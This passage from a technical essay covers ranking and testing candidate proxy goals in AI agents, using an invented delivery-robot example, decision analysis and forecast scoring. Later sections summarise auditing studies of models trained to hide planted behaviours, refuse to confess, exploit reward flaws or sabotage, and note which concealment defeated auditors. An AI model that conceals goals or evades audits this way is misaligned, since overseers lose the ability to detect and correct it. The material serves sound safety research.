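where p is the probability that the feature is responsible and c is the cost of its test. Any order that doesn't follow the ratio has at least one pair of neighbours the wrong way round, and swapping them lowers the expected cost. Repeated swaps lead to the order by ratio.

In *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013) prove the rule this way and apply it to motorcycle engines. They asked mechanics how likely each possible fault was, how long each check took and in what order they would check the faults. The table shows one mechanic's answers for an engine that idles badly.

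| Possible fault | Probability | Minutes to check | Mechanic's order | Order by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| air leak | 0.526 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| idle speed setting | 0.263 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| clogged jet | 0.105 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| excess fuel from the pump | 0.105 | 30 | 4 | 4 |

The mechanic's order takes 50 minutes on average and the order by ratio takes 32. Over five symptoms and two mechanics, ordering by ratio saved an average of 14% of the time. However, Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated the times for both orders from the estimates that had determined the order by ratio, so that order could not have come out slower. They did not time any repairs. The mechanics also disagreed about which faults were most common, possibly because some of them worked on newer motorcycles than others. One mechanic accepted the new order, but the other preferred his own because it followed the chain of causes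 through the engine.

A decorrelation test can miss its target, so the ratio also needs the test's sensitivity. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes the equivalent search for an object in one of several boxes, where a searcher may look in the right box and fail to see it. The best next box is the one with the highest value of

current probability × chance of detection / time to search.

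A test that finds nothing lowers the probability that its feature is responsible and raises the probability of the others. Suppose one of two features is responsible, each is equally likely, and each test detects its feature half the time. If the test of the first feature finds nothing, that feature's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the other's rises to 2/3, so the developers should test the other one next.

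The ratio also works if several features may independently be responsible and the developers only need to find one of them. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, gives this rule for checking a system that fails when any of its parts fails.

### Averting the most loss

Most investigators who rank candidates have not yet seen a failure. They want to prevent harm, and a test prevents harm only if the agent pursues the candidate, the test exposes this and the developers then repair the agent. The expected loss that a test averts is therefore

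probability × sensitivity × harm,

and dividing this by the cost of the test gives the *priority ratio*.

Suppose the developers of the delivery robot suspect five proxy goals before they deploy it. The robot may head for green doors, because most addresses in training had one, or always leave parcels in the same corner of a property. It may try to make its scanner register "delivered", whether or not it has delivered anything. It may seek bystanders' approval and so hand parcels to whoever looks pleased to get them. Or it may favour large parcels. The figures below are invented. Testing time is in days of work, and harm and averted loss are in units of $10,000 over the first year of deployment.

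| Candidate | Probability | Sensitivity | Harm | Cost | Averted loss | Priority ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green doors | 0.30 | 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 5.4 | 1.08 |
| fixed corner | 0.20 | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| bystander's approval | 0.10 | 0.6 | 100 | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |
| scanner's "delivered" signal | 0.05 | 0.5 | 400 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| parcel size | 0.02 | 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

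With the same probabilities, developers who only wanted to explain a known failure would test the corner first, then green doors, parcel size, approval and the scanner signal. Parcel size would come third because its test is quick, even though an agent pursuing it would do almost no harm.

If the robot is already making deliveries and the developers will run all five tests anyway, the order affects only how long each failure continues. Suppose the losses build up evenly over the year. Testing green doors before the scanner signal delays the scanner result by 5 days, which adds 10 × 5 / 365, or about 0.14 units of loss. Testing the scanner signal first delays the green-door result by 40 days, which adds 5.4 × 40 / 365, or about 0.59 units. By the same argument about swapping neighbouring tests, the priority ratio gives the best order. This is a version of Smith's rule for scheduling jobs,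 which dates from 1956.

### When a large test does not fit the budget

The developers may have a fixed number of days before deployment, too few to run every test. They then have to choose the set of tests that prevents the most loss, and choosing tests by their priority ratio may not produce that set.

Suppose the robot's developers have 45 days. They go down the list by ratio and choose each test that fits in the remaining time. The tests for green doors, the fixed corner and approval take 22 days. The scanner test needs 40 days, so they skip it and test parcel size. These four tests avert 13.29 units and leave 20 days unused. The scanner and green-door tests together would take exactly 45 days and avert 15.4 units, the most that any selection can avert in that time.

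Following the ratio would give the best selection if the developers could buy any fraction of a test, because moving a day from a test with a low ratio to one with a higher ratio would always avert more loss. It also works well when each test takes only a small part of the budget, but it can work poorly when one test takes most of it. Suppose the 23 days left after the first three tests could buy part of the scanner test at its usual rate. That part would avert 23 × 0.25, or 5.75 units, for a total of 18.95. No selection of whole tests can beat this total, so following the ratio loses at most about 5.7 units. With five candidates, a computer can compare all 32 possible selections.

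A limit on the number of tests also makes other ordering rules unreliable. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) studies a searcher who pays to open boxes and keeps only the best prize. In its example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. The alpha process is sure to save either 55 or 100, while the omega process has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. After research costs and delays, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But if the company can develop both in turn, it should start with omega, because a success there would make alpha unnecessary. The best single choice is therefore not always the best place to start, although the difference here is small: starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

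Developers can also change the tests themselves. Suppose a 10-day version of the scanner test has a sensitivity of only 0.2. It averts 0.05 × 0.2 × 400, or 4 units, so its ratio is 0.40 instead of 0.25. Together with the four shorter tests, it takes 35 days and averts 17.29 units, more than the full scanner test and the green-doors test avert together. But the developers would learn little about the scanner signal if the robot passed, because the probability that the robot pursues it would fall only from 5% to 4%.

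Tests can also share setup work. If the scanner and approval tests both need simulated customers, and building them takes 10 days of each test, the two together take 45 days instead of 55 and avert 16 units. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) studies this kind of saving for systems in which one broken part is enough to cause a failure. Pooling tests is another way to save time.

### Assumptions behind the ratios

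Ordering by ratio is optimal only under assumptions that *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (2013) calls quite restrictive. That paper, which is about repairing a machine, assumes that there is exactly one fault, that each action addresses one fault, and that costs stay the same. The priority ratio requires slightly different assumptions, namely that the candidates are independent, that their losses add up, and that every finding leads to a full repair.

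Candidates are not independent if the result for one changes the probability of another. A robot that seeks bystanders' approval may be more likely to pursue the scanner signal too, since both are signs of success that it can obtain without delivering anything. Suppose the probability that it pursues the signal is 30% if it seeks approval and 2.2% if it does not, so that the overall probability is still 5%. If the robot fails the approval test, and the test gives no false alarms, the scanner's priority ratio rises from 0.25 to 1.5. If it passes, the ratio falls to 0.17. The approval test is therefore worth more than its own ratio indicates. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour boxes whose contents reveal something about other boxes, but he doubted that a simple rule could capture this.

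According to Ünlüyurt, finding the order that requires the least expected effort is NP-complete when test results can depend on one another in arbitrary ways, so no known method solves every large case quickly. One fast method guarantees an expected effort of at most four times the minimum. In practice, investigators can group related candidates, test one from each group early, and then recalculate.

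The losses from two candidates can't be added together when both cause the same damage. If the robot heads for green doors, and for a fixed corner when there are none, repairing its attraction to doors may only send it to the corner more often, where the parcel is still in the wrong place. The developers would have to repair both to avert the loss, so the two should be one item on the list.

It is often too generous to assume that a repair removes all the harm. If developers expect it to remove only half, the averted loss halves. If they would deploy the robot unchanged whatever the result, the test averts nothing. False alarms also reduce the test's value. If a robot that ignores green doors still fails the test 10% of the time, the chance of a needless repair is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. If such a repair wastes 10 units, the expected waste is 0.7 units, which comes off the 5.4 that the test would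 otherwise avert.

Developers can sometimes repair a fault without testing for it, for example by retraining the robot with doors of random colours. Suppose this would certainly remove any attraction to green doors, and that a day of work costs $2,000, or 0.2 units. Retraining at once removes an expected loss of 6 units (0.30 × 20) for the cost of the repair. Testing first costs 1 unit and averts an expected loss of 5.4 units, and the developers pay for the repair only in the 27% of cases where the robot fails the test. Retraining without a test is better if the repair costs less than about 2.2 units, or 11 days of work. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) analyses a similar option in Weitzman's problem, where the searcher may take a box without looking inside, and finds that it can change both the best order and the point at which to stop.

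### What a better estimate is worth

The choice of the scanner and green-door tests depends heavily on the 5% estimate for the scanner signal. If the true probability is q, the scanner test averts 200q units. With green doors it beats the four cheaper tests only if

200q + 5.4 > 13.29,

so q has to be above about 0.04. Before they commit 40 days, the developers might therefore look for screening evidence, for example by searching the robot's logs for occasions when the scanner registered a delivery that had not taken place.

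Suppose they think q is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, which averages 0.05, and that a perfect screen would reveal which value is right. If q is 0.01, they run the four cheaper tests and avert 13.29 units. If it is 0.09, they choose the scanner and green doors and avert 18 + 5.4 = 23.4 units. The average is 18.35, compared with 15.4 without the screen, so the screen is worth about 2.9 units, or $29,000. Decision analysts call this the value of information, which Ronald Howard formalised in 1966.

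This assumes that the screen doesn't use any of the 45-day budget. If it takes up to three of those days, the developers no longer have time to test both the scanner and green doors. If q is 0.09, they then have to pair the scanner with the fixed corner, and the screen's value falls to about 1.1 units. If the screen takes more than five days, they don't have time to test the scanner at all, and the screen has no value.

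A less accurate screen is also worth less. If it identifies the right value of q 80% of the time, it is worth about 1.3 units. Below about 63%, it is worth nothing, because the developers would choose the scanner test whatever the screen showed. SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of lecture slides, gives the general theorem that if free evidence might change a decision, it is strictly better to wait for it.

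The same calculation shows which other estimates deserve more work. The best selection would change if the probability for approval rose from 10% to above about 13.5%, or if the one for green doors fell from 30% to below about 10%. The probability for parcel size would have to rise from 2% to 49%. Developers with time to refine another estimate should therefore start with approval and not spend time on parcel size. The value of running several screens can't be found by adding their separate values, because one result may settle a choice that another screen would also have informed. Kalagnanam and Henrion make this point about tests in general.

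### Updating after each result

Every result changes the list. If the robot passes the green-door test, and the test gives no false alarms, the probability that it pursues green doors becomes

0.30 × 0.1 / (0.30 × 0.1 + 0.70) = 0.04.

A second test of the same kind would avert 0.04 × 0.9 × 20, or about 0.74 units, for 5 days of work. Its ratio is 0.15, compared with 1.08 for the first test, so approval and the scanner signal now come ahead of it.

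Even 0.15 may be too high, because it is based on the assumption that the second test has a fresh 90% chance of exposing the robot. Lidbetter's formula for repeated searches relies on the same assumption. Repeating the same scenario adds little, so it makes more sense to change the conditions, for example from noon to dusk, and estimate the new test's sensitivity separately.

If the candidates are independent, a clean result for green doors leaves the other probabilities unchanged. If a failure has already occurred and one feature must be responsible, a clean result raises the other probabilities, as in the search for an object among boxes. Clean results can also lower the other probabilities, though this effect is weaker. The probabilities began with a guess about how many candidates on the list the agent pursues. If sensitive tests find no sign that the agent pursues any of the ten likeliest,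 that guess was probably too high, and the developers should lower the remaining probabilities.

If the robot fails the green-door test, the developers retrain it. Retraining changes the robot slightly, so it may have a new proxy goal, and earlier clean results may no longer hold. The quick tests, such as the two-day test of the fixed corner, are worth repeating to find out. It may also make sense to finish the tests already under way before retraining, so that one round of retraining can deal with several faults.

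### When the probabilities are unreliable

The rule proposed earlier for estimating probabilities gives each one a range, from one third of the estimated odds to three times those odds. For the robot, these ranges do not determine most of the order of testing.

| Candidate | Range of probability | Range of priority ratio |
|---|---|---|
| green doors | 13–56% | 0.45–2.0 |
| fixed corner | 8–43% | 0.35–1.9 |
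| bystander's approval | 4–25% | 0.14–1.0 |
| scanner's "delivered" signal | 2–14% | 0.09–0.68 |
| parcel size | 1–6% | 0.01–0.09 |

Parcel size almost certainly belongs at the bottom, but the order of the other four could easily be wrong. Kalagnanam and Henrion's results are mildly encouraging about errors of this size. When they varied the mechanics' estimates at random, the order by ratio kept its advantage until typical errors reached a factor of about 2.5. A factor of 3 is slightly larger, and the motorcycle problem did not involve harm, which is often even harder to estimate.

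Mistakes about severe candidates also lose the most. Leaving the scanner signal untested forgoes about 27 units if its true probability is 14%, while leaving green doors untested forgoes about 10 if the true probability is 56%. One way to allow for this is to reserve part of the budget, perhaps a quarter, for unlikely but severe candidates and rank these by the upper end of their ranges. A quarter of 45 days is about 11, enough for the 10-day version of the scanner test but not the full one. The share is a matter of judgement. Candidates that could cause irreversible harm should already be on a separate list.

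When investigators have no usable probabilities and only want to find one responsible feature, they can choose an order that limits the worst case. Lidbetter describes the best strategy against an opponent who hides an object in one of several boxes, choosing the place where it takes longest to find. With perfect tests, the searcher arranges the boxes in a circle, picks a starting box with a probability proportional to its search time, and searches the boxes in order around the circle. For the robot's five tests, this takes about 47 days on average, whichever feature is responsible, while any fixed order takes 65 days if the responsible feature comes last. However, this strategy ignores everything the investigators know about the agent, so it is usually better to base the order on even rough probabilities.

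### Multiplying scores from 1 to 5

Many organisations score each risk on a few short scales and multiply the scores, instead of estimating quantities. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method that car makers use to find weak points in a design, engineers score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to get the failure's risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

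Suppose the robot's developers score probability, harm and ease of testing from 1 to 5. The upper limits for scores of 1 to 4 are 3%, 8%, 15% and 25% for probability, and 5, 15, 50 and 150 units for harm. For ease of testing, a test scores 5 if it takes up to 2 days, 4 for up to 5 days, 3 for up to 15, 2 for up to 30 and 1 for anything longer.

| Candidate | Probability score | Harm score | Ease score | Product | Priority ratio |
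|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green doors | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 | 1.08 |
| fixed corner | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 | 0.90 |
| bystander's approval | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 | 0.40 |
| scanner's "delivered" signal | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| parcel size | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.03 |

The scores happen to give the same order as the priority ratio. But if the harm from pursuing the scanner signal were 4,000 units instead of 400, the signal's ratio would be 2.5, the highest on the list, while its product would still be 10. The top category has no upper limit, so a serious loss and a ruinous one get the same score.

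The scoring has another fault, which shows when the ease of testing is left out. The products of the probability and harm ratings are 15 for green doors, 12 for approval and 10 for the scanner signal, but the expected losses are 6, 10 and 20 units, which is the reverse order. Cox (2008) warned of this in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which criticises the coloured tables that turn ratings of frequency and severity into a priority. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than random choice. The robot's candidates follow this pattern, and lists of proxy goals may often do so.

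Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent, but the one-ounce leak is classed as negligible and rated medium, while the ten-pound leak is rated high. Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Krisper traces many such errors to ordinal scales, which only rank things. A harm score of 4 means more harm than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as much, so the product of two scores has no clear meaning.

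Even the direction of the scale can change the order. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a review of 30 papers from the oil and gas industry, of which 25 used high scores for greater risks and five used low scores. Reversing the robot's scores for probability and harm, so that 1 is the worst, gives the scanner signal 4 × 1 = 4 and approval 3 × 2 = 6. The lowest product now comes first, so the scanner signal overtakes approval even though the estimates are the same. The reviewers also found that small changes in the category limits could greatly alter the ranking, and found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions.

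Defenders of risk matrices reply that the faults are less serious in practice or that better design can reduce them. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the condition under which Cox expected matrices to perform poorly. The matrix still put the infections with the highest calculated risks in a higher category than the rest, although risks within the low category varied a thousandfold. Vatanpour and colleagues found wrongly ordered pairs only after adding four artificial cases. They conclude that organisations should keep using matrices to start discussions but not to make decisions. The test was weak, because the infections fell into only two of the four risk categories and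 the severity figures were judgements.

In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. These scales separate hazards of very different sizes more clearly, and adding scores on them corresponds to multiplying the quantities. If each step on the robot's scales for probability and harm is a factor of about 3, then green doors, approval and the scanner signal all have a total of 8. Their true expected losses differ by a factor of about 3, so the tie is imprecise, but the scores no longer rank them in the wrong order.

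Scores are good enough for a quick first pass through hundreds of candidates. For the shortlist, developers who can choose between "3% to 8%" and "8% to 15%" can usually give a rough percentage, which lets them use the priority ratio. The risk priority number from failure mode analysis doesn't suit this purpose, because it gives a higher priority to faults that later tests would probably miss. When developers are choosing a test, a low chance of detection is a reason to rank that test lower or design a better one.

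### When to stop testing

If the developers only want one responsible feature, they can stop when they find it, but if they want to avert loss, they should keep testing until no remaining test would avert more than it costs. A day of testing costs $2,000, or 0.2 units, so a test is worth running only if its priority ratio is above 0.2. The four candidates other than parcel size all meet this threshold. Testing them takes 62 days and averts 23.2 units, compared with 15.4 for the best selection that fits into 45 days. The extra 17 days would cost 3.4 units and avert another 7.8, so the developers have a good argument for a larger budget.

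If the robot passes all four tests, the ratios for repeating them fall to between 0.11 and 0.17. All are below 0.2, so testing stops unless someone thinks of a new candidate proxy goal, or a test that is more sensitive or uses fewer resources.

The robot may still be unsafe to deploy after testing. The expected loss from all five candidates was 38.1 units before the tests. After four clean results it is still 15.7 units, or $157,000. About two thirds of that comes from the scanner signal, because its test misses half of the robots that pursue it. The developers have to weigh the remaining expected loss against what the robot will earn. They could also ask customers to confirm each delivery, so that they would soon discover any false signal from the scanner.

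## Checking the ranking and finding what it missed

If developers rank a candidate too low, they can discover the mistake only by testing that candidate. The tests they do run can make the ranking look better than it is. Nine of Ravuru and Srivastava's ten top-scoring shortcuts were real for one text classifier, but nobody knows how many of the other 162 were. To check a ranking, developers have to record what they expect, test some candidates they don't expect to matter, and compare the results with their predictions.

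### Writing the forecasts down first

Before the first test, investigators write down the probability that each test will detect the proxy goal it targets. If false alarms are negligible, this is the probability that the agent pursues that goal multiplied by the test's sensitivity. The delivery robot had a 5% chance of pursuing the scanner's "delivered" signal, and the test had a sensitivity of 0.5, so the forecast was 2.5%.

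In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout explains that members of the team that studied the maze agent individually recorded predictions throughout the project, to guard against hindsight bias and to notice when a result surprised them. TurnTrout also promised to publish the results whether or not they confirmed the team's hunches.

One commenter on the post pointed out that someone who records only a prediction can explain away its failure and keep the assumption behind it. The commenter suggested also writing down what to expect if the assumption is false. For example, the robot's developers might write that green doors should matter more than the fixed corner if networks favour whatever is easy to detect, and that the two should be about equally likely to matter if networks don't.

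### Testing a random few from the bottom

Suppose the robot's developers have a list of 200 candidates (all figures invented). They test the top 20 and find that the robot pursues five of them. They then test 20 of the other 180, chosen at random, and find that it pursues one.

The share is 25% at the top and 5% in the random sample, so the ranking was probably useful. But if 5% of the 180 are proxy goals, that makes nine, with eight still undiscovered, more than the six the developers have found. This estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for one case in 20 runs from 0.1% to 25%. Even if the sample had contained none, the 180 could still include about 23.

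The draw has to be random, because developers who pick the low-ranked candidates that look most suspicious are making a second ranking, which may share the faults of the first. They can still save effort by giving slow tests a smaller chance of selection, as long as they correct for it when they estimate how many proxy goals the ranking missed. If they draw one in five of the quick tests and one in 20 of the slow ones, each proxy goal that a quick test exposes counts as five, and each that a slow test exposes counts as 20.

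Pooled tests suit this part of the list because most candidates are unlikely. If eight independent candidates each have a 2% probability, a reliable pooled test and any follow-ups take about 2.2 tests on average, compared with eight for testing each one separately.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure for forecasts of this kind is the Brier score,

B = (1 / n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to an outcome, and oᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

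The table scores the forecasts for the robot's five original candidates under two imaginary results.

| Candidate | Forecast that the test exposes it | Squared error if only green doors are exposed | Squared error if only the scanner signal is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| green doors | 0.27 | 0.533 | 0.073 |
| fixed corner | 0.18 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| bystander's approval | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| scanner's "delivered" signal | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.951 |
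| parcel size | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Brier score | | 0.114 | 0.212 |

A forecaster who doesn't rank the five candidates, and gives each the same probability of 0.11, scores 0.168 in both cases. The ranking scores better than this if the test exposes green doors and worse if it exposes the scanner signal. Because one surprise can change which forecast scores better, five results are far too few to judge a ranking.

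The comparison matters even more when proxy goals are rare. If the agent pursues 5% of the candidates, someone who forecasts 5% for every candidate scores 0.0475. That score looks excellent, but the forecasts are useless for choosing what to test because they are all the same.

### How the forecasts about the maze agent fared

TurnTrout's post also invited readers to predict what the agent would do when the cheese was outside the top-right corner, which features of a maze would affect its choice, and what the team would find inside the network. An appendix listed 11 more detailed statements. Most were versions of the claim that the agent is more likely to take the cheese when a certain distance is shorter and the other distances are held fixed.

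One commenter gave a probability for every statement. Peli, a member of the team, later published the regressions on distance described earlier, which settle most of the statements. The next table covers five statements about the cheese. Each distance in them predicted the agent's choice when Peli used it alone, but only two kept a clear effect in the expected direction when he included the others.

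| Distance from the cheese to | Measured in | Forecast | Squared error, distance used alone | Squared error, other distances held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the fork in the path | steps | 73% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| the corner square | straight line | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| the corner square | steps | 92% | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| the corner block | steps | 82% | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| the corner block | straight line | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
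| Brier score | | | 0.03 | 0.45 |

On the question as TurnTrout worded it, the commenter did much worse than someone who always answered 50%. The commenter also assigned probabilities of 32% to 40% to four statements about the distance from the fork to the corner, none of which the regressions supported. Including those four improves the score only to 0.31. The table leaves out the straight-line distance from the cheese to the fork because its effect disappeared in a second batch of runs.

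The commenter was right that the agent is more likely to fetch cheese near the corner, but wrong to expect four closely related measurements to matter separately. A list of candidate proxy goals can contain similar near-duplicates, and unless investigators decide beforehand what counts as a confirmed candidate, the same forecasts can look excellent or terrible.

Some of the looser predictions also failed. Two commenters expected the agent to stop going for the cheese beyond some distance, but Peli describes the effect of distance as fairly smooth. One of them also thought straight-line distance to the cheese would matter and walking distance would not, but the evidence is stronger for walking distance.

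Readers also had to divide 100% between a single objective, several goals that depend on context, and something stranger than either. Those who gave all three figures put between 15% and 60% on several goals, the answer the team reached. This question is harder to score fairly because the team both wrote it and judged the answer, and it favoured shard theory, which describes an agent's decisions as the product of a changing combination of simpler drives. One forecaster had also talked to the team about its results beforehand. TurnTrout promised a retrospective with the team's own predictions, but it does not seem to have appeared.

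### The feature nobody listed

A random sample from the list can't reveal a candidate that is missing from it. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a blog post, suggests that the CoinRun agent might have learned either to pick up the coin and go to the end of the level, or just to go to the end. It mentions only in a footnote that the agent might always travel to the right, which is the possibility that the test with a permeable wall favoured.

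It therefore makes sense to give "a feature nobody listed" its own probability. Suppose the robot is already leaving parcels in the wrong place and exactly one feature is responsible. The developers give green doors 35%, the fixed corner 25%, the other three candidates 20% between them, and an unlisted feature 20%. If the robot passes the tests for green doors and the corner, each with a sensitivity of 0.9, the probability of an unlisted feature rises to

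0.20 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.60) = 0.43.

At that point, the developers may learn more from rereading the failed deliveries than from testing the other three candidates. If they had left out the extra entry, they would have assigned too much probability to those three.

The starting figure of 20% is a guess, but investigators can roughly check whether a list is nearly complete. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice, and the same arithmetic works for lists. If two investigators separately write down 20 and 15 candidates, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have named 25, so about five are missing. The real number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to think of and overlook the same candidates.

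Investigators can also look for failures without naming a candidate proxy goal. They can vary many features of the environment at random and measure only whether the agent achieves the intended goal. Or they can use a program to search for levels where the agent falls far short, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did.

### Models with a known hidden goal

In an ordinary investigation, nobody knows all of the agent's proxy goals, so finding none could mean either that the agent is safe or that the method failed. To test the method, researchers train a model to have a particular hidden behaviour, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. They call such a model a *model organism*.

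In one such exercise in 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, and three of four human teams found it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes that exercise and notes that human audits are hard to repeat, because people can't audit a model again once they know the answer. It therefore uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor.

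The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. In each attempt, the auditor could write 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), not counting the output of its tools. It then had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With 16 attempts per model for each of 13 sets of tools, the auditor could write about 290 million tokens in total.

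The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second language model wrote varied openings of texts for the model under study to continue. Success also depended on the type of training. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess.

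Auditors reliably found behaviours that appeared in ordinary replies, such as flattery, but often missed those that appeared only in particular situations. One type of model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, so the auditor was also given a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model then wrote messages from users at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with weaker training against confessing.

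Even strong evidence didn't always help. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and auditors mistook this for sycophancy even though they had received summaries that described it directly. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one. For proxy goals, this suggests that adding missing hypotheses to the list may help more than improving its order.

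Other exercises have had better results on easier targets. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an automated auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditor examine five models. They identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and two benign models are too few to measure the rate of false alarms. A method that wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

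These exercises compare tools or test a single method, so they don't establish whether a ranking beats testing in random order. Investigators could use AuditBench to find out, by ranking all 14 behaviours for each model and counting how many they had to test to reach the right one. A random order would take 7.5 tests on average, and so would any fixed order, because each behaviour occurs in four models. An average well below 7.5 would therefore mean the investigators had learned something about the individual models. They should also count the effort spent on every wrong guess, whereas AuditBench lets the auditor make up to nine without penalty.

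### Whether planted goals resemble accidental ones

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a model on it directly, whereas a proxy goal only accompanies what training rewards. Results on planted goals might therefore not carry over to proxy goals, and could be either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Optimism may be misplaced partly because narrow training leaves unusual marks. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms built from seven models and found that comparing a network's activity before and after such training can reveal what the training was about. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that these marks may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely. But they also trained their models to hide the behaviour, which may make them harder to audit than a robot that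 pursues green doors and has no incentive to hide it.

Careless planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained on example answers to follow a hidden decision rule. Their chat quality scores had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Their scores for natural-looking reasoning, which measured how hard it was to tell their reasoning from the original's, had fallen to 46.7%. Retraining with pairs of better and worse answers largely repaired the damage. The models that recovered the most general ability tended to become easier to audit with the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into words.

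A similar link appeared in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). The more of the original model's general knowledge a model had kept, the better the logit lens revealed its planted quirk, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Nineteen models are a small sample, and the correlation doesn't establish what caused the difference. Still, it's a good reason to check that a model with a planted quirk otherwise behaves normally before using it to judge a method.

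Wang, Bau and Wallace also propose blending each trained model with the one it came from:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

A value of q slightly below 1 may keep most of the planted behaviour while restoring other abilities. They tried this on a new set of medical models with planted shortcuts, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. They checked each shortcut with pairs of cases that differed only in the feature that triggers it. A model passes if it gives the biased answer when the feature is present and rarely gives it otherwise. These shortcuts are closer to proxy goals than a secret loyalty is, although the models answer exam questions rather than act in an environment.

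Researchers may not need to plant proxy goals to test a ranking. Someone could give investigators only the training histories of Brown and Young's 298 maze agents, ask them to rank the candidates, and compare the rankings with the preferences the agents showed in tests. Those preferences arose as side effects of training, so the comparison would avoid the problem of artificial goals, at least for small agents in mazes.

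### Signs that a ranking is failing

A failure in deployment that matches no candidate on the list is the clearest warning that the list is incomplete, but it is easy to dismiss. The maze team expected its agent to have two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner. In some mazes the agent settled well short of the corner, and the team at first wrote these cases off as exceptions. They later concluded that the agent's goals were richer than the two they had looked for. Keeping a written record of unexplained failures makes it harder to dismiss each one.

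Another warning sign is that the confirmed candidates are spread evenly over the ranks. Suppose investigators test all 30 candidates for the complaints agent and confirm those ranked 3, 11, 19 and 27. Their average rank is 15, close to the 15.5 expected from a random order. A random order would put all four in the top nine only about once in 200 times, so that result would be hard to explain by chance. Investigators can't make this check if they have tested only the top of the list, which is one more reason to test some lower-ranked candidates.

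The results may also change when developers retrain an agent with a different random seed, as happened with the colour and shape preferences of some maze agents. In that case, evidence from other agents can't justify a probability close to 0 or 100% for a particular agent.

A list from a single person or tool deserves suspicion even before any test. In AuditBench, some auditors received summaries of conversations from Petri, an auditing tool whose standard scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage. Auditors with these summaries found models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But they found models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 without them. They also questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Investigators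 are less likely to narrow the search this way if they write their own lists before they see anyone else's.

### When to rank again

A ranking applies to one agent, with certain abilities, in one setting. Further training can change what the agent pursues, including goals that the training did not target. When Hunter and colleagues pushed language models towards one trait, the other traits moved up or down by about a quarter as much on average. These side effects tended to be larger when the target trait moved further. The ratio was similar for prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It comes from deliberate attempts to change a trait, so it is only a rough guide to routine updates, but these results suggest that a large update justifies a new ranking even if its purpose is unrelated to the candidate goals.

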